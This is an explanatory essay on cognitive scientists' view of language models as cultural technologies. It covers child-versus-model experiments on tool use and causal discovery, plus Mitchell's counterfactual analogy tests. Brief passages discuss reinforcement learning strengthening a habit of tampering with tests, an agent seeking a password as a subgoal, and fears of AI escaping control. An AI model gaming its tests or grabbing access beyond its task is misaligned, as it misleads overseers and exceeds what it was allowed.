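# Cognitive Scientists' View of Language Models as Cultural Technologies, Not Agents

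## Language models, agents and the cognitive scientists' claim

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write fluent prose, answer questions and produce working computer code, and scientists have argued over what they are since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Many AI researchers and company leaders see them as the beginnings of a general intelligence that may come to exceed human intelligence and, some fear, escape human control. Several cognitive scientists (researchers who study how people and animals perceive, learn and reason) think this view is misleading. Alison Gopnik, Melanie Mitchell and Gary Marcus, who are among the most prominent, each argue in a different way that it is a mistake to treat a language model as a mind with goals. The argument bears directly on AI risk because, if language models are more like libraries than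 agents, they could still misinform people but would not plot against them.

### From text prediction to agents

A language model is a neural network, a program in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. The strengths of the connections between units, called parameters or weights, determine the network's output for any given input. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters, according to Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). A training program sets them automatically, in stages.

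In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network learns to predict text that people have written. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words; GPT-4's software splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. The training program then gives the network a stretch of text without the next token, and the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In Mitchell's example, "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", a good model gives "deserved" or "expected" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one.

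The usual penalty for a poor guess is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually followed. If the next word was "deserved" and the network gave it a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At 0.3, it would be about 1.20. The back-propagation algorithm works out which direction to change each parameter to lower the penalty, and the training program adjusts each one slightly in that direction before moving on to more text. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, according to Millière and Buckner.

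Researchers disagree about what a network learns by predicting text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting the next word well requires a model of the world and of the people in it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never come near human intelligence. Mitchell, who quotes both, concludes that whatever world models these systems may have are unlike ours.

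A pretrained model continues text but does not yet answer questions dependably, so developers train it further. They use examples of conversations and instructions, and also reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Sometimes human workers compare several replies and pick the best, and developers turn those choices into a reward. Sometimes a program checks the result, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. The model makes many attempts, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the steps that led to high scores. Gopnik and her colleagues use the phrase "imitation engine" for language models. The phrase fits pretraining, which rewards resemblance to what people wrote. It fits reinforcement learning with a checkable result less well, because that training rewards success and can strengthen a method that appears nowhere in the human text.

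The finished model by itself still only produces text. An AI agent is a language model inside a loop. An ordinary program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a file editor and a command line. The model's output contains a request to use one of them. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An agent told to repair a piece of software may run the tests, read the error message, open the faulty file, change a line and run the tests again. The model predicts more tokens at each step, but the loop as a whole responds to what happens in the world and can run for hundreds of steps without human intervention.

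### Pursuing a goal and having one

The word "agent" covers both systems that pursue a goal and systems that have goals of their own, and much of the disagreement over AI risk comes from confusing the two. Goal-directed behaviour means choosing and adjusting actions to reach a goal, whoever set it. A chess program looks for moves that lead to checkmate, changes its plan when the opponent does something unexpected, and sacrifices its queen if that wins, but its programmers chose the goal. Having goals of one's own means originating them. A woman whose club pays her to play chess also tries to win, and might make the same moves as the program, but she also has goals the club didn't give her, which may include earning a higher salary or quitting to study law.

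An agent that repairs software clearly shows goal-directed behaviour, though its user set the goal. It also generates intermediate goals that the user never mentioned, such as obtaining a password to open a locked file. These goals derive from the task, as capturing a rook derives from the aim of checkmate, and the agent needs no wishes to form them. Mitchell writes that a language model has no body, no conception of itself and no "self-generated desires or motivations". If she is right, the model has no goals of its own, but it could still pursue a goal skilfully, as a chess program without desires does when it beats nearly every human player, and it could still cause harm in doing so.

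Some cases do not fit neatly into any of these definitions. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, which may not be what the developers intended. If a model is rewarded for passing tests, for example, training can strengthen a habit of tampering with them. Nobody chose that goal, and it would be odd to say the model came up with it the way a person decides to study law. Many people who worry about AI risk are concerned about such goals, which someone looking only for humanlike desires will miss.

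### Gopnik, Mitchell and Marcus

Alison Gopnik is a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how young children work out the structure of the world from little evidence. In her essay *Stone Soup AI*, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), she classes language models with "cultural technologies" such as writing, print and libraries, which give people access to what other people have created. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) contrasts models with children, who find things out for themselves. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to social institutions in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*.

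Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, studies conceptual abstraction and analogy-making in humans and AI, according to the notice for her 2025 lecture *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*. She asks whether a model that solves a problem has grasped the general idea behind it or has found another way to the answer that will fail on a variation of the problem. She is more tentative than Gopnik about the library comparison. She presents it as one useful metaphor and says that researchers, herself included, are still looking for good ones.

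Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known commentator on AI, regards language models as pattern matchers that do well near their training examples but fail in unforeseen ways further from them, so that nobody can safely depend on them. The critics share this concern about brittleness to a degree. Mitchell illustrates it with a school problem about a man who picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then twice the first number, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis is irrelevant, so the total is 190. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant remarks of this kind made several models of the time do much worse.

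Each of the three claims could be wrong without the others being wrong, so evidence against one does not refute the other two. A model with a perfect grasp of abstract ideas would still, on Gopnik's account, be working with second-hand information. A pocket calculator is reliable, but nobody thinks it has concepts. An agent that fails one time in three may still do a great deal of damage when it succeeds. A defender who switches between the claims without saying so can make the overall position look stronger than it is. None of the three, taken alone, shows that a language model in a loop cannot pursue a harmful goal.

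### What cognitive science brings

Small children and animals cannot explain how they think, so the psychologists who study them infer it from behaviour. Gopnik gave the economist Tyler Cowen an example in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025). A three-year-old who is asked whether a pattern of conditional dependencies points to a confounding cause will give a reply that makes little sense, but the child's behaviour shows quite rational revision of beliefs based on evidence. Researchers on language models face the same gap between what a subject can report and what it can do, with the added difficulty that a model's reports are fluent whether or not they are accurate.

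The field's cautionary tale is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, had apparently taught him to calculate, read and recognise musical notes, and Hans answered by tapping his hoof. In 1904 an expert commission found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran experiments, which he describes in *Clever Hans*. In one series, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no human present knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the sum.

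Pfungst next tested which sense Hans used to get help from the questioner. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 89 per cent of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, and in 6 per cent of the 35 in which he could not. In another 11 tests nobody could tell whether he had caught a glimpse, and Pfungst counted those separately. This mattered because smaller blinders had earlier left 39 of 108 tests in doubt, and Hans was right in 72 per cent of the doubtful ones. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight and concluded that the horse needed no visual sign. In fact, Hans was skilled at reading questioners' involuntary movements. They bent slightly forward after asking a question, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number.

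Similar mistakes turn up in AI. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell told Quanta Magazine about a system that could answer questions about diagrams in scientific papers even when the experimenters withheld the diagrams, because something in the wording of the questions gave the answers away. Her Yale Review essay describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy, but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her 2025 lecture, she says that AI researchers largely ignore the control experiments that would expose such shortcuts.

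Psychologists also use the method on each other. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which infants watched a wooden circle try to climb a hill while a triangle pushed it up or a square pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the triangle, and the experimenters concluded that babies prefer those who help. In 2012 another group noticed that the circle had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce, the infants' preference moved with it. The original study's first author responded with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. That took seventeen years, on a much narrower question than whether a machine understands. Animal researchers do not always meet their own standards either. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that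 too many papers still pass peer review without proper controls for cueing.

Controls can also keep sceptics about AI from wrongly concluding that a model lacks an ability. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) recall that dogs long seemed unable to keep track of a hidden object. The standard test moved the reward inside a container, and the dogs followed the container. Later studies with other measures suggest that dogs can do it after all. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz compare this to language models' poor performance at arithmetic with large numbers. It seemed to show that the models could not handle numbers, but much of the trouble came from the way software splits numbers into tokens. According to Millière and Buckner, GPT-3 received "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". Performance rose greatly when researchers reduced this problem.

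Millière and Buckner suggest a sensible way to guard against both errors, which is to start from the deflationary hypothesis that a model merely looks up answers in an enormous memory and see whether the evidence can refute it. They think it can, since models also blend patterns from their training data into new outputs. A deflationary description is a good starting point, but it becomes a prejudice when no result would count against it. Gopnik, to her credit, has named a result that would. In a Los Angeles talk reported by the John Templeton Foundation, she said that a system that explored the actual world by itself and changed what it thought as a result would be closer to the autonomous intelligence of a two-year-old.

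It is much less clear whether any of this helps to forecast engineering. Pfungst could take his time because Hans did not change, but companies release new language models every few months, and a careful experiment on one reveals little about its successor. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she "never would've dreamed" that training on human language and images could bring AI to where it is now. She fairly points out that the enthusiasts have a poor record too: Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that machines would do any human work within twenty years, and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, who are now in short supply. But engineers' bad forecasts don't show that psychologists are good at forecasting. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Mitchell's *Why AI is harder than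 we think* wished that she and Marcus would build models and make quantified predictions. That is a reasonable request, because showing that an ability is missing does not establish how long it will be missing.

Mitchell observes that governments might regulate AI's uses as they regulate medical devices or car designs if it is a new kind of tool, but might limit the computing power used to train it if it is an agent that may go rogue. Gopnik thinks the idea of AI as a rogue agent distracts from the real worries, and likens it to the legend of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes control. Several people who heard her in Los Angeles thought she might be underestimating the danger. Experiments, forecasts, a public debate, claimed discoveries and a security incident between 2018 and 2026 all bear on who was right. For each, the question is whether seeing AI as a tool corrected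 a mistake about risk or caused one.

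## Children and language models compared on the same tasks

Gopnik and two of her doctoral students at Berkeley, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, first stated the imitation-engine view in full in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), and supported it with experiments on children and language models. They object to treating a language model as an individual and then debating how intelligent it is, a habit they see even in the phrase "an AI". The models they tested date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones have done far better on a similar task, so the experiments are now mainly interesting for what the researchers inferred from them.

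### Passing on and finding out

On their account, human knowledge depends on two kinds of mental process. Transmission passes a belief or skill from one person to another as faithfully as possible, whether or not it is correct. People use truth-seeking processes, such as perception, causal inference and theory building, to work out the structure of the world from evidence, and they revise their conclusions when new evidence contradicts them. The two kinds of process can conflict. Children who watch someone carry out a long series of actions often copy every step, including unnecessary ones, which psychologists call overimitation. This is a quick way to learn a complicated skill, but a child who has only copied does not know which steps matter and cannot adapt when the situation changes.

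"Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation" argues that language models are powerful tools for transmitting existing information, but that nothing in their training objective serves the search for truth. It objects to the word "hallucination" for a model's false statements because the word implies that the system can tell true representations from false ones. Text contains a great deal about causes because people write down what they find out, but someone had to discover it first, usually by doing something to the world and watching what happened. A person who has only read that barometers fall before storms cannot tell from this whether pushing the needle down will bring rain, but could find out by trying it.

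Yiu and colleagues allow that transmission can produce a kind of novelty. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. They count this as generalising within what is already known, and reserve "innovation" for inferences that go beyond it. They think model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system builds a model of its surroundings from the results of its own actions, comes closer to truth-seeking than language models do, although such systems were still very limited.

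An experimenter sees only the answer, not how it was produced. A pupil who gets an exam question right may have understood the subject or just remembered the lesson. Cognitive scientists who view language models as cultural technologies instead use the models to study what can be learned from text. If a system trained only on text can do something, then text alone is enough to teach it. If the system fails, the ability may require contact with the world. Failure is much weaker evidence, since a model can also fail because it is too small or because its training never rewarded the behaviour.

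### A circle without a compass

The tool experiment takes away the usual tool for a job and offers three other objects. In one scenario, the job is to draw a circle without a compass, and the objects are a ruler, a teapot and a stove. The innovation question asks which object to use. The right answer is the teapot, which has nothing to do with geometry but has a round bottom that can be traced. The imitation question asks which of the same objects goes best with a compass, and the right answer is the ruler, though it is useless for drawing the circle. The stove is irrelevant to both questions. The researchers expected language models to do well on the imitation question, because text links rulers with compasses, and worse on the innovation question.

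The 42 children, aged three to seven (average 5.7), watched animations of the scenarios. The 30 adults had an average age of 27.8. Five language models received the scenarios as text. The order of the options affected the models' answers, so the researchers asked each model every question six times, once for each possible order, and averaged the scores.

| Group | Imitation question | Innovation question |
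|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 (XXL) | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 9 per cent on the innovation question, well below the 33 per cent or so expected from choosing at random among the three objects. It wasn't guessing, and it probably chose the wrong object so often because of the association between the ruler and the compass. This is the best evidence in the article for the imitation-engine view. But the authors' summary, that the models "again choose the ruler rather than the teapot", fits GPT-4 badly, since GPT-4 picked the useful object three times out of four. GPT-4 scored 9 points below the children, but the data don't clearly separate the two. The standard errors were about 3 points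 for the children and 4 for GPT-4, which gives the difference a standard error of roughly 5. The authors say only that GPT-4 was less innovative than adults.

The gap had been wider a few months earlier. *Imitation versus Innovation*, the preprint of May 2023, mentions GPT-4 but does not test it, and describes models as "much less capable than both adults and children". The researchers had also asked the image generator DALL-E 2 to draw people solving such problems. It drew ordinary tools in use reasonably well but failed to show how an unusual one would do the job. The conference abstract *Discovering New Functions in Everyday Tools by Children, Adults and LLM's* (Yiu and Gopnik, 2023), which mentions 40 adults instead of 30, likewise reported that the models tested "did not near human-level performance", a claim that the results of one newer model later made doubtful.

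### The blicket detector

The tool task is open to the objection that people have written about tracing round objects. In 2000, Gopnik and a colleague, David Sobel, had designed another test meant to avoid handed-down knowledge. A machine lights up and plays music when certain objects, called "blickets", are on it. The word and the machine are both invented, so a child can't have heard which blocks are blickets. The machine may follow a disjunctive rule, under which any one blicket sets it off, or a conjunctive rule, under which it needs two together. Psychologists call a belief about which kind of rule applies an overhypothesis. A child who knows that the machine needs two blickets can stop testing blocks one at a time.

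In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) had 85 children aged four and five play with an on-screen version at a science museum. The children first watched demonstrations of two machines. For some, the demonstrations made it clear that one machine was conjunctive and the other disjunctive, while for the rest the evidence was ambiguous. They could then play for as long as they liked with a third machine and three new objects. On average they lit it up within half a minute and kept experimenting for a couple of minutes more. Of those who had seen the informative demonstrations, 71 per cent produced enough evidence to settle which objects were blickets, compared with 32 per cent of the others.

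A program that chose the most informative tests needed about four. The children ran more tests and still often fell short, partly because they were checking possibilities the researchers had not planned for. About two thirds tried the same objects in a different order, and some tested the empty machine. They identified blickets better than chance but far from perfectly. The 2023 article describes children's performance more favorably, saying that even four-year-olds discover the machine's structure.

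Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) gave the puzzle to AI systems in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*. The language models, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, were given a description of the demonstrations and a full set of results for the third machine, so they had nothing to explore. When the demonstrations had established both rules, GPT-3 matched the new machine to the right rule every time, and PaLM did so in three cases out of four. They were worse at naming the blickets. When a machine had a single blicket, GPT-3 named it along with six other objects, some of them from the earlier machines. PaLM got everything right when the prompt included two worked examples and stated the two rules, but struggled when the examples did not state the rules. The team also trained reinforcement-learning agents, which learned the machines they trained on but failed on types held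 back from training. The researchers concede that this may not have been a fair test, because only a handful of types exist.

The 2023 article turned this into the claim that language models "did not produce the correct causal overhypotheses from the data", while young children did. The article also draws on tests of ChatGPT and LaMDA, which may have done worse. But GPT-3 and PaLM had mostly got the overhypothesis right when the demonstrations supplied it, and their mistakes were about the blocks. The museum researchers had not asked the children which rule the machine followed, because children of that age seldom give a meaningful answer. The evidence that children infer such rules comes mainly from older studies in which the experimenter supplied the data. The harsher version persists in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), whose survey of earlier work describes GPT-3 and PaLM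 as unable to reason about causal structure from observations alone.

### Twelve nursery experiments for LaMDA

In *Comparing Machines and Children*, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) turned twelve classic experiments from developmental psychology into written questions for LaMDA, Google's conversational language model. They ran each experiment ten times and scored the answers from 0 to 5, where 5 meant as good as a child's. They chose LaMDA partly because Google had not trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which might have removed revealing mistakes.

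LaMDA averaged 4.33 on social and moral understanding, 2.91 on perception, 2.86 on theory of mind (working out what other people believe) and 1.34 on causal reasoning. It scored a tolerable 3.42 on a puzzle in which one gear drives another, but only 2.02 when two gears had to drive each other, a less common arrangement. On the blicket tasks its scores ranged from 0.44 to 1.12. LaMDA's answers in pilot runs had cited published blicket papers, so the researchers renamed the objects "Zerpdas". LaMDA then identified the Zerpda as a bright blue wig. The researchers suggest that language contains much of what children know about helping and harming, but that discovering causes takes exploration of the real world.

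LaMDA's scores refute the popular idea that a language model has a mental age. It failed to keep count of birds that flew behind a curtain, which five-month-old infants can reportedly do, but did well on problems that children solve much later. The explanation in terms of language and exploration is less certain. LaMDA's only perfect score came on a scenario about a helper and a hinderer, where it always preferred the helper. The large replication of 2024 did not find this preference in infants, so LaMDA may have matched a textbook description of babies more closely than their actual behavior. Several of the original experiments also measured where infants looked, which is a different task from answering a written question about preferences. These objections do less to explain LaMDA's very low scores on the blicket tasks.

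### Newer models choose their own tests

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik, let six newer models explore, which GPT-3 and PaLM had no chance to do in the museum study four years earlier. Participants saw four objects, some of which were "nexioms", a new word meant to keep people from thinking of the blicket literature. They could test any combination as often as they liked, and then had to name the nexioms and say whether the rule was conjunctive or disjunctive. With 16 possible sets of nexioms and two possible rules, there are 32 hypotheses, so a random guess would be completely right about 3 per cent of the time.

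A test's value is measured by how far it narrows the set of possible hypotheses. If N hypotheses fit the evidence before a test and M fit afterwards, the test has yielded log₂(N/M) bits of information, so cutting 32 hypotheses to 16 yields one bit. The rule can be identified faster on a disjunctive machine. If object A alone turns the machine on, A is a nexiom and the rule must be disjunctive. On a conjunctive machine, single objects do nothing, and when A and B together turn it on, that result alone doesn't show whether A, B or the pair was responsible.

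The table shows how many people and model runs got both the objects and the rule right.

| Group | Conjunctive machine | Disjunctive machine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
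| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult. When it succeeded on the conjunctive machine, it used 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for successful adults. The paper describes the result less generously, stating that the models "still lag behind the top-performing human explorers". Those explorers are the six adults whose answers were fully correct, and they needed 8.5 tests. Few participants of any kind would do well in this comparison, because the six were picked for their success.

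The result has limits that favour the sceptics. The 24 runs for each machine consist of six arrangements repeated four times with the model's randomness turned off, so they are not 24 independent trials. The participants knew before answering that only two rules were possible. No children took part, and earlier studies found children better than adults at conjunctive rules, so GPT-5 outperformed adults on a task where adults are weak. The other five models did worse than adults on the conjunctive machine, several by a wide margin. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* also cites a 2026 benchmark on which smaller language models improved with scale but remained far from revising their hypotheses flexibly.

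In the human half of the experiment, some adults only watched a recording of another participant's tests. On the conjunctive machine, 45 per cent of them identified the right objects, against 69 per cent of those who ran their own tests. Another group proposed tests but saw the outcomes of someone else's, and only 12 per cent got the objects right. People seem to benefit from seeing the results of tests they chose themselves. In the older comparison, GPT-3 and PaLM were in the same position as the adults who only watched, which is a handicap for humans too. This can't account for the whole difference, because Samiei and colleagues found that models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests.

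### A missing ability or a missing signal

"Ruler" is a likely next word after a question about compasses and "teapot" isn't, so pretraining encourages the mistake that text-davinci-003 made. That mistake reflects what the model had learned, and doesn't rule out that a similar network with additional kinds of training could learn to pick the teapot. GPT-4 mostly did pick it, and Yiu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this is due to its training on images or to reinforcement learning from human feedback. DeepSeek's reasoning model solved all the disjunctive machines and its chat model fewer than half, but the reasoning model also took about a minute for each test and the chat model about five seconds, so the difference could be due to training, thinking time or both.

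None of this refutes the 2023 paper's careful claim that machines "may need more than large scale language and images" to match a child. Developers have since added other kinds of training, above all reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, so GPT-5's success doesn't prove that imitation is enough. But anyone who used the 2023 results to predict what later models could do was wrong within about three years.

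The "yet" in *What Children Can Do That Large Language and Language-and-Vision Models Cannot (Yet)* limits the finding to particular systems at a particular time. A later system might pass, though the title doesn't specify what would have to change or how long that might take. The Association for Psychological Science's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, drops this qualification from its headline and quotes Yiu comparing the systems to a new form of library or search engine. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, still call the causal learning of language models "very limited" and cite studies from 2021 to 2024. Six months later, Yiu and Gopnik were co-authors of the nexiom paper, which includes a GPT-5 score of 22 out of 24 in its table.

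As a defender can point out, GPT-5 has probably read countless accounts of how to run a controlled experiment, perhaps including the blicket papers, and was imitating good scientific practice. The same is true of the adults, who learned at school to change one thing at a time. But GPT-5 could not have read which two of these four objects work this machine, so finding out was a small act of innovation by the authors' own definition. For judgments of risk, the method matters more than the label, because an agent that can discover by trial what operates an unfamiliar system isn't limited to what it has read.

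### Empowerment

GPT-5 experimented because the researchers gave it a problem. The museum children kept playing after they had solved theirs, though nobody was paying them to. Gopnik has recently proposed explaining this drive in terms of "empowerment", a quantity that Daniel Polani and colleagues first formulated in research on simulated evolution. A system that seeks empowerment tries to increase the mutual information between its actions and their outcomes, whether or not the outcomes are rewarding. Mutual information is I(A;O) = H(O) − H(O|A), where H(O) is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, and H(O|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

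A baby might have two buttons, each beside a lamp. The left lamp is on whenever the baby presses its button and off otherwise, while the right lamp flickers at random whatever the baby does. If the baby presses each button half the time and each lamp is on half the time, the uncertainty H(O) is 1 bit for either lamp. Knowing what the baby did removes all of that uncertainty for the left lamp, so the baby's empowerment is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. It removes none for the right lamp, so the baby's empowerment there is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A dial with four equally frequent settings and four matching levels of brightness would give 2 bits. A baby seeking empowerment would therefore look for effects that it can both control and vary.

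A system that seeks only new information would get stuck on the right-hand lamp, because each flicker provides more of it. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after the example of a curiosity-driven program that keeps watching static. A system that seeks empowerment avoids the problem because it ignores whatever it cannot influence. The 2025 paper gives the example of an infant who discovers that moving a stick moves the things it touches, and who can later use the stick to pull in a toy that is out of reach. It also reports an experiment in which both children and adults were sensitive to how controllable and how variable an effect was.

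They argue that empowerment and causal knowledge go together. They define causation by intervention, so that X causes Y if intervening to change X would change Y. Learning what one can control therefore helps reveal causes, and a better causal model brings more control. They admit that existing mathematical theories do not yet fully describe this connection. The standard theory of causal learning does not cover a learner that uses its causal model to choose its next experiment, and reinforcement learning systems do not usually build causal models from their own actions.

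The proposal supports the idea that a training signal was missing, since its authors hope that empowerment will "enable" causal learning in machines as well as explain it in people. Others have already built empowerment into reinforcement-learning agents, which explore better as a result. The proposal also fits poorly with the library comparison. Gopnik is interested in how children learn, but a system rewarded for control, whatever its purpose, would gain abilities useful for almost any later goal.

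## Melanie Mitchell's tests of abstract reasoning

GPT-5 could find out by trial which objects set off an unfamiliar machine, but a system can learn something new and still be unable to apply it when the problem changes slightly. Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues study this kind of failure. They take puzzles that AI models solve well, alter them in ways that barely affect people's performance, and measure how far the models' scores fall. Meanwhile, models' scores on the best-known puzzles of this sort have risen from almost zero to almost perfect.

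### Concepts and shortcuts

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), Mitchell and David Krakauer, her colleague at the Santa Fe Institute, concede that humanlike understanding has no rigorous definition but argue that it depends on concepts. They define a concept as a mental model of a category, a situation, an event or oneself, including knowledge of what causes what. Ptolemy's astronomy, which piled circles on circles, could predict the planets' positions, but Newton's theory was more compact and explained their motion by a single cause, gravity. Someone with a model like Newton's can explain the motion, apply the model to new cases and work out what would happen if things were different. Mitchell and Krakauer thought that the AI systems of 2022 lacked these abilities, apart from "limited sparks" in the largest language models.

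Their main example of success without understanding is BERT, an early language model that came close to human performance on a test of arguments. One item argues that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The solver has to choose which statement fits the argument, that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. Researchers found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer across the test. When they rewrote the items to remove this clue, BERT did no better than guessing.

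Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that many other tests contain clues that people never notice but a model trained on billions of words can use. They think a model might be able to score near-perfectly on any such test without humanlike understanding. On its own, this suspicion cannot be refuted, because a sceptic can attribute any good score to an undiscovered clue. Researchers can test it by varying the task, since a solver that has the concept should do about as well after a change that does not affect the concept. But the change may make the task harder in some other way, an objection Mitchell's critics have pressed.

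Mitchell and Krakauer also allow that machines might understand in their own way. They ask whether it would still make sense to call correlations shortcuts if, on a vast scale, they could do everything that concepts do.

### A reordered alphabet

Douglas Hofstadter, with whom Mitchell built early computer models of analogy, devised letter-string puzzles as a simple setting for studying how people make analogies. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? The rule "replace the last letter with e" gives i j k e, while "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet" gives i j k m. Most people answer i j k m. The answer i j k e isn't wrong, but it depends on a less abstract rule.

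In the counterfactual version, the experimenter supplies a different alphabet. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) gives the example of an alphabet with b and u swapped, which begins a u c d e and has b between t and v.

Now suppose a u c d changes to a u c e, and the task is to change q r s t in the same way. Again only the last letter has changed, from d to e, and e still follows d in the new alphabet, so the rule is the same as before. The letter after t in the new alphabet is b, so the answer is q r s b. A solver that uses the familiar order will answer q r s u.

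The term "counterfactual task" comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), in which Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models on a range of tasks with altered conditions. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, which suggests that they could generalise to some degree. But Wu's team concluded that the models' abilities depended partly on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

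### The dispute with Webb, Holyoak and Lu

The dispute began when Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, of the University of California, Los Angeles, published *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They gave GPT-3 letter strings, grids of digits with one missing, word analogies and pairs of stories, without any training on the tasks. On most types of letter-string problem, GPT-3 beat the average of 57 students. Webb and his co-authors concluded that the model had developed an emergent ability to reason by analogy. Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023). When they used an artificial alphabet and wider gaps between letters, GPT-3's accuracy dropped on most types of problem, while people's remained high.

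Lewis and Mitchell ran a larger version of this test. They made 28 alphabets by reordering between 2 and 20 letters, and added alphabets of symbols such as punctuation marks. They recruited 263 people online and gave each person 14 problems. In some problems, the target string was changed in one or more ways, such as by doubling its letters, reversing their order or replacing them with numbers. The table shows accuracy across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one.

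| Solver | No twist | One twist | Two twists | Three twists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

On problems without a twist, people did about equally well whatever the alphabet, but the models did much worse with the altered ones, especially those made of symbols. The harder problems reveal less about this difference because people and models both did badly on them. GPT-3's near-tie with people in the one-twist column also makes it look better than it was, since its figure leaves out the symbol alphabets. On the original problems, Lewis and Mitchell got much the same scores from GPT-3 as Webb's team. But their human participants did better than the students in Webb's study on the problems without a twist, so GPT-3's lead over people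 had depended partly on which people it was compared with.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the altered alphabets tested counting. They argued that a model must work out each letter's position to find the next letter in a scrambled list, and that language models count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used code to number the letters without being told to, and did about as well as people. It did clearly worse without code. They also pointed out that 46 per cent of GPT-4's errors followed a valid but less abstract rule, as in the answer i j k e, compared with 39 per cent of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

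Lewis and Mitchell answered that nobody needs to know b's position in a scrambled alphabet, such as sixth, to see which letter comes after it. They had good evidence for this from a check before the main test, in which they asked the models to name the next letter in the altered alphabets. GPT-4 was right every time without code, but it often failed to use the next letter in an analogy. Lewis and Mitchell added that code helped less on problems that required sorting a string or repairing a faulty one.

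The comparison by Webb's team is also flawed. They told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only its answer, while the version with code wrote out its reasoning at length first. Its better score could come from counting correctly, writing out its reasoning, or both.

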